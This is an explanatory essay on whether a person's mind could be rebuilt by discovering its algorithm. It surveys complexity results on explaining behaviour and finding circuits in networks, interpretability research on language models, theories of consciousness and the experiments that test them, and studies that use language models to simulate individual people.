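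Suppose one method needs n² steps to process n observations and another needs 2^n. With 100 observations, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second takes about 10^30. At a trillion steps per second, the second would take longer than the age of the universe. With 500 observations, it would take about 10^150 steps, so a faster computer would hardly help.

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be tractable. A list of 100 names has about 10^158 possible orders, yet merge sort finds the alphabetical one in fewer than 700 comparisons. To prove that a problem is intractable, mathematicians have to show that no fast method works in every case. The proofs below also rely on the standard assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are quick to check.

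### Inferring an explanation from behaviour

In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagined a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has an error-free list of situations and what somebody did in each. She wants an explanation that fits the whole list and is short enough to publish. The explanation can be a function, which specifies the possible behaviours in each situation, or an algorithm, which also specifies the steps that produce them.

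They proved four theorems about functions and four matching ones about algorithms:

- If explanations can be any length, then for some ways of writing them down, no computer program can solve the problem in every case.
- If there is a maximum length, a program can always solve it.
- Even with a maximum length, the problem is intractable for some ways of writing explanations down, including when every candidate explanation describes something a brain could compute quickly.
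- Once somebody proposes an explanation of limited length, checking it against the list is tractable.

A maximum length makes the search finite but still enormous. There are about 3 × 10^141 possible strings of 100 letters, and a scientific theory usually takes more than 100 letters to state.

Gaps and errors in real data generally make the task harder. It remains intractable even if the explanation has to fit only half of the observations. Assuming that the mind has a particular general design doesn't make it tractable either, unless the design is very simple. The result holds even for systems with few internal states and simple rules, and Rich and colleagues think human cognition is probably more complicated than that.

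These theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every possible mind. They don't show that the human mind is one of the hard cases, or that nobody will guess its algorithm. Rich and colleagues recommend that scientists try many approaches, because any fixed procedure might search only a small part of the possibilities. Progress on the algorithmic route could therefore come suddenly from a good idea, but nobody can predict when by estimating how much data to collect.

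### Finding circuits when every connection is visible

Dr Conjectura sees only behaviour, whereas a neuroscientist can also look inside the brain. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much looking inside helps. It studies multi-layer perceptrons, artificial networks in which each layer of simple units passes signals to the next. The researcher knows every connection and its strength, and wants to find a circuit, meaning a subset of the units that explains something the network does.

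| What the researcher wants to find | Is there a fast method for every network? |
|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network for one input | No |
| A circuit of limited size that does so for every possible input | No, and this is harder still |
| A limited number of units whose removal changes the output | No |
| A limited number of units that includes at least one from every circuit sufficient for the behaviour | No |
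| A circuit of any size that works for one input, plus one unit it can't work without | Yes |
| Units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Yes |

The lesion question is hard because a function may have backups, so researchers may have to remove several parts together before anything changes. Jonas and Kording needed only 3,510 lesions per game to test their transistors one at a time, but there are about 8 × 10^28 ways to choose ten of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no shortcut works for every network, even if the number of layers is limited, and they ruled out several standard kinds of approximate answer. Adolfi and van Rooij had already found, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), that a related task remains hard to solve, even approximately, when the usual practical obstacles are removed.

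It is easier to find a working circuit with one essential unit. A researcher can remove units in turn until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes no more tests than there are units, but the circuit may still contain many units that do nothing useful, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why circuits found in artificial networks often look right on the test examples but turn out to be wrong elsewhere. Finding units that respond to a particular kind of input is also easy, but it is much like drawing the tuning curves that were misleading on the chip.

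There are other ways around the theorems. Finding a small circuit for one input belongs to a well-studied class of hard problems, and programs that often solve such problems in practice might work here too. Checking whether a behaviour survives damage is feasible if the researcher considers only a small group of units. Trained networks might have some structure that makes them easier to analyse than the worst case, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. A brain might have such structure too. The proofs don't cover a brain's feedback loops and chemistry, but those features give no reason to expect an easier search.

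### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) object to the idea of reverse-engineering a mind at all. They argue that the term "reverse-engineering" covers two incompatible procedures, one for substances and one for computers.

Their example of a substance is porcelain. Europeans bought it from China for centuries without knowing how to make it. An alchemist in Saxony produced true porcelain in 1708, and a few years later a Jesuit missionary sent home detailed descriptions of the Chinese method. Europeans could judge an imitation by comparing properties such as its whiteness and translucency with the original's. Each match was further evidence that they had the right recipe.

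For computers, the example is the Soviet bloc's copies of IBM's System/360 mainframes. IBM's machines went on sale in 1965, and the first copy appeared in 1971. The engineers wanted machines that would run IBM's programs and give the same outputs, whether or not the parts were alike. One model had a combination of features found in no single IBM machine. Similar parts or activity would have been poor evidence of success, since identical laptops can run different programs and very different computers can play the same video.

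According to Guest and colleagues, many neuroscientists describe the mind as a computer but study it as if it were porcelain. They compare activity in an artificial neural network with activity in a brain, and take a strong correlation as a sign that the two work the same way. Guest and colleagues add that both historical projects relied on espionage, and that the Soviet engineers also had documents and licences. Nobody designed the brain, so there are no plans to steal. They conclude that reverse engineering is not a workable method for studying minds.

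The warning about correlations is sound, and the chip's imitation brain waves support it. But the two procedures don't compare intermediate steps, which the algorithmic route needs. Bubble sort and merge sort produce the same output, but looking at the list halfway through can distinguish them, because merge sort leaves separate sorted blocks. Similar internal activity can therefore be evidence of a shared algorithm if a theory specifies which intermediate steps to compare. The copying route is closer to the porcelain case, since its supporters want to match every property that matters, and for them a growing list of matches is reasonable evidence.

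Guest and colleagues also point out that no general procedure can decide whether two computers would always behave alike. This does not contradict Rich and colleagues' proof that quick checking is possible, because their proof covers only checks against a finite list of observations. An algorithm could fit everything a scientist had recorded about a person and still behave differently from that person in a new situation.

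### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks are a useful comparison because researchers have most of the access to them that neuroscientists lack with brains. They can read every weight (the strength of each connection), record all the activity and repeat any experiment. If full access were enough to explain a mind-like system, these networks should be the easiest to explain.

A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, spent years trying to break a model into understandable components and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering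 a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve tools that inspect this activity and to use them for monitoring. One related tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates how small changes in a layer's activity affect what the model does next, averages this over many pieces of text, and uses the result to read out concepts. If a model had to name the capital of the country where Kyoto is, a tool like this might show "Japan" partway through. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version that identifies such intermediate steps more reliably, although they presented the work as preliminary.

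Lindsey's reasons for the change of direction include an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour and the fact that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the change doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible. Still, researchers had far better access to these networks than anyone has to a brain, and they learned to read some of the contents before they could explain the whole mechanism. Neuroscientists may also learn to read some thoughts before they can explain how the brain produces them. Detecting what someone is thinking about wouldn't supply the algorithm that produced the thought.

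### Byrnes's case for optimism

Steven Byrnes, who argued with McLean about whether brains have a software level, claims that people can understand anything useful a brain does, including everything that makes him who he is, and write their own code to do the same. With a future brain scan and enough understanding, he thinks a conscious version of him might run on fewer than 100 GPUs. If he is right, the algorithmic route could use far less hardware than the detailed emulation described earlier, which would need an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 GPUs.

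The microprocessor result and the theorems make it harder to argue from "an understandable algorithm exists" to "people will find it", but neither refutes Byrnes. The microprocessor's workings are perfectly understandable, and the neuroscience methods failed anyway, so their failure on brains wouldn't show that brains have no understandable algorithm. The theorems concern methods that work on every possible system, whereas Byrnes only needs people to understand one kind of brain.

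Artificial networks are a bigger problem for Byrnes's claim. People wrote the code that trains these useful networks, yet nobody can fully explain what the trained networks do. Byrnes could reply that the research is young, and that the training procedure is short and well understood even when its results aren't. The brain's rules for learning may likewise be much easier to understand than what a particular brain has learned. That would make a general theory of the mind easier to reach, but it gives less support to his claim about everything that makes him who he is.

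These networks also show that people can write useful code without understanding how the result works. That would be enough to build a machine that only had to recognise faces or hold a conversation, but the algorithmic route to consciousness requires knowing which procedure produces experience. The quick check that Rich and colleagues proved possible doesn't help either, because it compares an explanation only with behaviour, which doesn't settle whether a system has any experience.

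## Experiments on theories of consciousness

A 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a 2024 count with looser criteria passed 200, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Five families of theory come reasonably close to instructions a programmer could follow. Integrated information theory (IIT) isn't one of them, because according to IIT no algorithm is enough to produce consciousness, but researchers have tested it against one of the five.

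### Global workspace theory

In 1988 Bernard Baars suggested that the brain contains many specialised processors, for jobs such as recognising faces or keeping balance, which work in parallel and unconsciously. Consciousness is what lets them share information. As a program, the theory is a loop:

1. Each processor works on its own input and puts forward a result, with a score for how important it is.
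2. The results compete for a place in the workspace, which has room for very little at a time.
3. The workspace broadcasts the winner to every processor.
4. The processors use it. Speech can report it, memory can store it, and planning can act on it. Their new results enter the next competition.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache proposed that the brain does this with long-range neurons, which are densest in the prefrontal cortex and a few other areas. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter this workspace. They say a conscious machine must also monitor itself, keeping track of what it knows and noticing its own errors.

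The competition should end abruptly. When a picture is just strong enough to see, about 250 milliseconds later activity either surges and spreads across the brain or dies away, with little in between. Dehaene calls the surge ignition, and *Distilling the neural correlates of conscious perception* (Dehaene, 2026) compares it to a phase transition, like water freezing.

### Theories that add a monitor

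According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* gives two examples of perception without this awareness: absent-minded driving, and blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to objects they say they can't see. To see an apple consciously, a program would need one state that represents the apple and another that represents the first state. But an ordinary log file also represents what a program is doing, and few people think log files make computers conscious. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly what a programmer should implement.

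Perceptual reality monitoring, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, is more definite. Activity in the visual system can come from the outside world, from imagination or from random noise. In this theory, a second network estimates the source of the activity. If it classifies the activity as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment, the person consciously sees what the activity represents. The second network doesn't have to reproduce the image itself. A programmer could train it on a mixture of real, imagined and random signals until it told them apart. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes a related model in which awareness varies along a single dimension, a level above a much richer representation of what the person perceives.

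According to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain needs a simplified model of attention to control it, much as it needs a model of the arm to reach for a cup. The model leaves out neurons and signals, so it represents attention as something intangible that takes hold of things. When people are asked about themselves, their brains draw on this model, and they answer that they have subjective awareness. To implement this theory, a program would need an attention mechanism, a model that predicts what the mechanism will do, and a way to use that model when producing speech.

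In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Michael Graziano built an artificial agent that had to catch a ball by tracking it with a movable spotlight of attention. The agent learned the task when it had an attention schema, a model of its own attention, and did much worse when they switched the schema off. This is evidence that such a model helps control attention. The agent couldn't talk, so the experiment didn't test whether the same model would lead a system to claim awareness.

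### Feedback and prediction

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory places consciousness earlier in processing, in the sensory areas. Signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual system, which is enough to sort objects into categories unconsciously. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and these loops bind edges, colours and surfaces into a scene. In Lamme's view, the loops make the scene conscious even if the person can't report it. A program that implements this theory is a network whose later layers feed back into its earlier ones. Many small programs already do this, so supporters must either accept that these might be conscious or say what else is needed.

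In predictive processing, each level of the brain predicts the signal from the level below and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. In the simplest case the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (signal − old estimate)

Here w is the weight the level gives to the error, and it depends on how reliable the signal is. If a level expects a brightness of 10, the signal is 14 and w is 0.25, the estimate moves to 11, then to 11.75, and keeps approaching 14. The brain presumably makes many such corrections unconsciously, so the rule can't be the whole algorithm of consciousness. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think predictive processing explains the structure of experience but not why experience exists.

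Active inference extends the idea to action. An organism chooses eye movements and shifts of attention that it expects to reduce its uncertainty. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, sum up the resulting theory of consciousness as "to see is to look". In this theory, what someone is conscious of can't change without active inference. They stress that this is only a necessary condition, so a program that met it might still lack something consciousness requires.

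### Comparing seen with unseen

Most evidence for these theories comes from comparing brain activity when people see something with activity when they miss it. An experimenter might flash a face for a few hundredths of a second and then cover it with a jumble of lines. The screen shows the same thing every time, but the person sees the face on some trials and not on others. Any brain activity that occurs only when the person sees the face might be part of the basis of consciousness.

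A person who sees the face also recognises it, remembers it, decides what to say and presses a button. These also produce brain activity, which is hard to separate from the activity tied to the experience. Some experimenters do without the button press and infer what people see from their eye movements. This matters most for the prefrontal cortex, where some activity is tied to reporting rather than to the experience. But people can still think about a face without reporting it, so this method doesn't remove all the other activity.

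*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* describes a way to reduce this problem. Participants counted how often a black rectangle crossed the middle of the screen, while faint bright lines in the background sometimes formed a face. One group knew nothing about the lines and missed them. A second group knew about the lines, and a third knew that they formed a face. The researchers found separate electrical signatures for seeing lines and seeing a face, though the groups also differed in what they expected.

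Brain activity that represents an image may not show that someone sees it. When each eye views a different picture, people usually see one at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that in monkeys and people, neurons in the temporal and prefrontal cortex switched between the visible picture and the suppressed one about every 60 milliseconds. So the prefrontal cortex sometimes represented a picture that the subject couldn't see. Workspace theorists would have to explain why this didn't count as a broadcast.

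### The Cogitate experiment

Supporters of each theory have usually tested it themselves and found evidence for it. To avoid this, the Cogitate Consortium persuaded supporters of workspace theory and IIT to agree in advance on which results would count against their theories. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

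The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. The pictures were easy to see, faced left, right or forwards, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, so half of the pictures in any block had nothing to do with the task. The researchers recorded blood flow with functional MRI in 120 people, magnetic fields outside the head in 102, and electrical activity from electrodes inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy.

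They tested three predictions:

- **Where the content is.** IIT's supporters expected to find the best information about a picture at the back of the brain, and no extra information in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists expected to find the content in the prefrontal cortex too.
- **How it lasts.** IIT's supporters expected activity at the back to continue for as long as the picture did. Workspace theorists expected one burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.
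- **Which areas synchronise.** IIT's supporters expected lasting synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that recognise faces or objects. Workspace theorists expected those recognition areas to link up briefly with the prefrontal cortex.

| Prediction | Result for IIT | Result for workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Electrodes at the back distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy, and adding prefrontal data didn't help | Prefrontal electrodes managed about 70%, but showed neither which way a face pointed nor which individual item it was |
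| How it lasts | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back followed the picture's duration, but information about its orientation faded after half a second | Many prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none of 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts |
| Which areas synchronise | Links with early visual areas were brief | The agreed measure found no support, though an exploratory one did |

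The worst result for workspace theory is the missing second burst of activity when a picture vanishes. The person's experience clearly changes at that moment, so the workspace should update. Poor equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same prefrontal regions responded strongly when pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected both bursts. The missing details, such as which way each face was pointing, are also a problem, because people plainly saw them.

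The lack of lasting synchrony is the worst result for IIT, but this evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's supporters blamed the sparse coverage and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. They took the other results as confirmation that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness.

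Workspace theorists emphasised the burst at the start, which came at the predicted time even when a picture was irrelevant to the task. They also objected that an experiment with only visible pictures couldn't test their central prediction, which concerns the difference between seen and unseen pictures. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the missing burst at the end, and they had agreed to the design.

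Ferrante and colleagues say they tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain because the theories' mathematical or computational cores are hard to test directly. A workspace theorist could therefore place the workspace elsewhere in the brain and keep the algorithm. So the experiment is much stronger evidence against the workspace's proposed location than against the algorithm that someone on the algorithmic route would want to program.

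It doesn't clearly favour the other theories either. Some higher-order theorists also expect to find the content of experience in the prefrontal cortex, and recurrent processing theorists look for it at the back of the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude that such a test counts against a kind of prediction rather than a single theory. They also found that only 6 of the 57 experiments they examined used pleasant or unpleasant content, even by their loosest criteria. An algorithm that passed the existing tests might therefore explain how people see letters without explaining why a burn hurts.

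### Later collaborations

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium was analysing a second large experiment on the same two theories, according to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*. In February 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues) described plans to test the theories in monkeys and mice, because researchers can record from single neurons much more freely in these animals than in people.

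Another consortium, INTREPID, is comparing IIT with active inference and with neurorepresentationalism, a form of predictive processing. One of its experiments uses an illusion in which a moving pattern makes a stationary dot seem to disappear. People either move their eyes to where the dot was or keep their eyes still while the whole display moves, so that the same image reaches the retina. If active inference is necessary for a change in experience, the dot should reappear sooner when people move their eyes. Robinson and colleagues were still collecting data when they published the plan in December 2025.

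A second INTREPID experiment concerns the eye's blind spot. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, IIT's supporters predict that differences in wiring distort a person's sense of space there even where neurons are inactive. This is an unusually good test for comparing the two routes, because in most algorithms a connection that carries no signal has no effect.

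Progress by this method is slow. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* notes that each collaboration takes years and covers only a few theories, and that theorists can revise their views afterwards. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen are harsher, arguing that the theories' core claims are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively" (quoted in Highfield, 2026, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*).

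In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, two of Cogitate's researchers, suspect that the field has wrongly assumed that waking experience is a continuous stream. If it isn't, the brain activity researchers have been searching for, which would sustain an experience for exactly as long as a picture is shown, may not exist.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

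Writing a theory as a program at least forces its supporters to be specific. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have done this for workspace theory. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2020) presents their Conscious Turing Machine, which is meant to be a simple model of consciousness rather than a realistic model of the brain. The machine has a huge number of processors and a short-term memory that holds one small chunk of information. At every clock tick, each processor enters a chunk in a knockout tournament, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all the processors.

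Chance decides each match, with the odds set by the chunks' scores. Suppose four processors enter chunks with scores of 5, 1, 3 and 1. The first chunk has a 5/6 chance of beating the second. The winner takes their combined score of 6 into the final, against 4 for the winner of the other match. The first chunk's chance of winning the tournament is therefore 5/6 × 6/10, or 1/2, which equals its share of the total score and would be the same wherever its processor sat in the tournament.

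Under the Blums' definition, the machine pays conscious attention to a chunk when all the processors receive it. In earlier papers, the Blums called this conscious awareness (Blum and Blum, 2024, *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*). They want people to judge such definitions by how well they match ordinary ideas about consciousness, how much they explain and whether they agree with scientific evidence.

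A working version of the Blums' machine could show that competition and broadcasting account for some facts about human minds, such as why people overlook obvious things while concentrating. It couldn't show that the machine feels anything, because the Blums define its conscious attention as receiving a message. A programmer could write a version with four processors in an afternoon. If workspace theorists don't want to call that program conscious, they need to specify how many processors consciousness requires or what the processors must be able to do.

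### A workspace nobody designed

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that something like a workspace had developed in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. They used a method called the Jacobian lens to find internal activity that the model could put into words. This activity made up less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but many other parts of the network used it.

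The researchers also changed the model's internal representations. While it read a Spanish passage, they replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, yet it continued the text in Spanish. The change affected what the model could report and reason about, but not its automatic prediction of the next word. When the researchers removed the strongest of these representations, the model's flexible reasoning got worse, but it kept most of its basic abilities.

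Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a landmark because it gives them a workspace they can take apart. They also list differences from the human version. A language model's signals pass through its layers in one direction, although each word it writes becomes input for the next. It has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. Its workspace can hold around six ideas, compared with three or four items in human working memory, and it was unclear whether these ideas compete as strongly as they do in a brain.

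The finding supports the idea that a workspace is a useful way to organise a flexible mind, since training produced one without anyone aiming for it. It doesn't show that a workspace is enough for experience. Dehaene and Naccache say that their theory includes nothing a machine couldn't copy, so for them the remaining question is how closely the machine's mechanism matches the one they describe. Someone who rejects the theory could accept every result and still see no evidence of experience.

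### The indicator list

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues tried to assess machines for consciousness without choosing between theories. In a 2023 report, revised for publication in 2025, they assumed computational functionalism and listed 14 properties that various theories treat as important.

| Source | Number | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | 2 | Feedback loops; organised, unified perceptions |
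| Global workspace theory | 4 | Parallel modules; limited capacity; broadcast to all modules |
| Higher-order theories | 4 | Monitoring that separates reliable perception from noise |
| Attention schema theory | 1 | A model of the system's own attention |
| Predictive processing | 1 | Perception that works by correcting predictions |
| Agency and embodiment | 2 | Learning to pursue goals; modelling how actions change what it senses |

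"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023) draws a list of indicator properties from scientific theories of consciousness. The more of these properties an AI system has, the stronger a candidate for consciousness it is. The report concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one.

Someone on the algorithmic route could build all 14 properties on the list into one machine and hope that at least one of the theories was right. This wouldn't help if none of the theories was complete, or if computational functionalism were false. Campero and colleagues also describe possibilities in between, such as the view that a conscious system must process information in continuous quantities or at a particular speed. If either were true, a digital program could follow the right steps and still lack experience.

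### The hard problem

Even if experimenters settled on one algorithm, it might still leave experience unexplained, as David Chalmers argued in 1995. He contrasted the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as how people tell colours apart, direct their attention or report what they feel, with the "hard" problem of why any of this comes with experience. The easy problems may take a century to solve, but they are all about how a system does something, so finding the mechanism solves them.

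A complete algorithm might explain why someone with a toothache groans, chews on the other side and phones the dentist. Chalmers argues that we could still ask why the toothache hurts. More detail about the mechanism wouldn't answer that, because it would only explain more of what the person does. *Illuminating consciousness* makes a similar observation about workspace theory, which explains how information becomes available for report but deals less with why that should feel like anything.

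This doesn't make the algorithmic route impossible. Chalmers himself thinks that laws of nature connect the right organisation with experience, and engineers can use a law that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. But their patients could tell them whether the headache had gone, and a machine's report that it is conscious is much harder to rely on.

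### The illusionist reply

Illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett think that explaining people's reports of consciousness is the whole task. In their view, people don't have the private, indescribable feelings that seem to create the hard problem, but their brains represent them as having such feelings. In 2018 Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, gave the name "meta-problem" to the question of why people say and believe that consciousness is so puzzling, which is one of the easy problems because talking is behaviour.

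Illusionists argue that a full explanation of why people believe they have feelings might not involve feelings. If so, people would hold this belief whether or not feelings existed, so the belief would not be evidence for them. Attention schema theory already offers such an explanation, tracing the belief to the brain's simplified model of attention.

Realists about experience can answer that an explanation might involve feelings without using the word. Physicists could explain entirely in terms of light and atoms why someone believes there is a chair in the room, and the chair would still be there. Many people are also more certain that toothache hurts than they could be of any premise in an argument against it. It's hard to see what experiment would change the minds of people on either side.

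If the illusionists are right, the algorithmic route becomes much easier. The builder needs a machine that describes its inner life as people do, and for the same reasons. The reasons matter because a language model can learn to talk about feelings from human writing. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed keeping a machine from learning what people say about consciousness, then seeing whether it develops similar ideas by itself. A machine that did so would probably have some of the mechanism behind human reports, but a realist would still ask whether it felt anything.

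### No agreed test

In 2006, Adrian Owen's team asked a patient who seemed entirely unaware to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home. Her brain responded just as healthy volunteers' brains did. Most people would accept this as good evidence that she was conscious, because she had a human brain and the volunteers could say what they were experiencing.

A machine built from an algorithm has no such comparison group. A machine with a workspace will pass a test based on workspace theory, but the result will convince only people who already accept the theory. Testing the machine's behaviour has the same problem, because people also disagree about whether behaviour is enough to show consciousness.

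Researchers now also disagree about what could count as evidence that a machine is conscious. In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that intelligence alone is not enough for experience, and that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming objected that they define intelligence as performing any function at all. As he points out in *The Elusive Self*, nothing a machine could do would then count as evidence of consciousness, so they would have ruled out machine consciousness before doing an experiment.

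Fleming compares the idea of consciousness apart from function to élan vital, the spark that some people once thought living things must contain. Biologists no longer needed that idea once they understood how life works. Chalmers had answered this comparison in 1995. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and biologists showed that these mechanisms could. He argued that experience remains puzzling even after we have explained everything the system does.

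Neither route offers a decisive test for consciousness, but researchers who copy a brain could at least compare the copy with an original that everyone agrees was conscious.

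## From a general algorithm to one particular person

An algorithm shared by all conscious brains would not specify a particular person. A song might remind one woman of her sister and another of her wedding. Even if workspace theory were correct and engineers built a perfect workspace, the program would not include either association. Such associations depend on memories, and reproducing a person also requires reproducing their skills and temperament. Brains hold memories and skills largely in their synapses, while temperament also depends on receptors and neuromodulators.

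Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, divides what an observer recognises as a person into six parts. Four belong to the person: the machinery that produces behaviour, dispositions, memory, and the way experience changes all of these. The other two, the current situation and events with lasting consequences, come from outside. Brunet suggests that the machinery and dispositions are easy to copy because people share them with others of their type, while the effects of a particular life are hard. This conjecture fits the algorithmic route, which would supply the machinery and perhaps the general rules of learning. The rest would have to come from data about the person.

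### Where the data could come from

A detailed brain scan would contain much of the missing information, but it would require measuring more than 100 trillion synapses, the same problem the copying route faces. A theory of how synapses store memories might allow a coarser scan, but nobody has one yet.

Long recordings of brain activity would leave the person alive, but a memory that never comes to mind during the recording may leave no recognisable trace in it.

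The remaining option is to use records of what the person said and did. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls rebuilding a mind's structure from records "reconstructive uploading". The records can include brain scans, but Chalmers (2014), in *Uploading*, regards reconstruction from a scan as much like ordinary uploading after a delay. Reconstruction is harder when the person left only letters, messages and videos. Even if it worked, people could still disagree about whether the result was the same person.

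Chalmers also asks why anyone would bother to reconstruct a particular person. Billions of people have lived, and our successors may not want to rebuild them all. Someone could leave money in a bank account to pay for their own reconstruction, but the financial system may not last. Chalmers has chosen instead to write about the subject, which might encourage somebody to reconstruct him.

### The diary argument in numbers

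The diary argument, in which a language model trained on someone's diary invents a childhood memory, depends on what Zanichelli and colleagues call an information bottleneck. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, including one that remembers nearly drowning at age six and one that doesn't.

A rough calculation shows how narrow the bottleneck is. Suppose someone produces 16,000 words a day for 70 years, counting speech as well as writing, and that a computer records every word at six bytes each:

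16,000 × 365 × 70 × 6 ≈ 2.5 × 10^9 bytes, or 2.5 gigabytes

A wiring map with 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each takes up 2.7 petabytes, about a million times as much as the text. Even with one bit per synapse, enough only to record whether it is large or small, the map would take up 21 terabytes, more than 8,000 times as much.

Real records are much smaller. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), described below, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. After cleaning, these came to about 1.16 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 5 megabytes at four bytes per token.

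A lifetime of text can't determine a wiring map, because there are more possible maps than possible texts of that length. But the algorithmic route doesn't need the whole map. Much of the wiring may be common to all human brains, and some of it may be random variation that makes no difference to the person. If the part that matters were less than about one eight-thousandth of the one-bit map, the text would be long enough to hold it. The text would still have to contain the right information, though, and people repeat themselves a great deal and never mention many of their memories.

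### Models built from interviews and questionnaires

Researchers have tested how well language models can imitate real people from such records. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent they were. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own.

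In the well-known original result, the models were 85 per cent as accurate on the survey as people were at repeating their own answers. The team has since rerun the simulations with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the new figures, people repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. Giving everybody the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3 per cent, which is already 75 per cent as accurate as people were.

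The largest test of this approach had a less encouraging result. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who took 2.4 hours on average. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used these answers to build a "digital twin" of each person from a language model. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared people and twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

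| What the model knew about the person | Park and colleagues: same survey answer | Peng and colleagues: closeness to the person's answer | Peng and colleagues: correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% (most common answer) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts, such as age and education | 60.4% | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Everything collected | 72.8% | 74.8% | 0.20 |

High closeness scores are easy to get. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale gets 83 per cent, and random answers scored 63 per cent. Adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts barely raised the closeness score.

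Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins' answers put the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point, as the model's were. The twins improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 is only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

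The two studies probably got different results mainly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues predicted views on subjects such as politics, religion and family, which the interviews and surveys had often touched on. The interviews alone contained the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar situations. Newer language models may also help, though Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement.

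Park and colleagues found a similar limit in their economic games. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of how people would divide money or whether they would cooperate. None of the simulations given these instructions did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. What people say about themselves may be a poor predictor of what they do when money is at stake.

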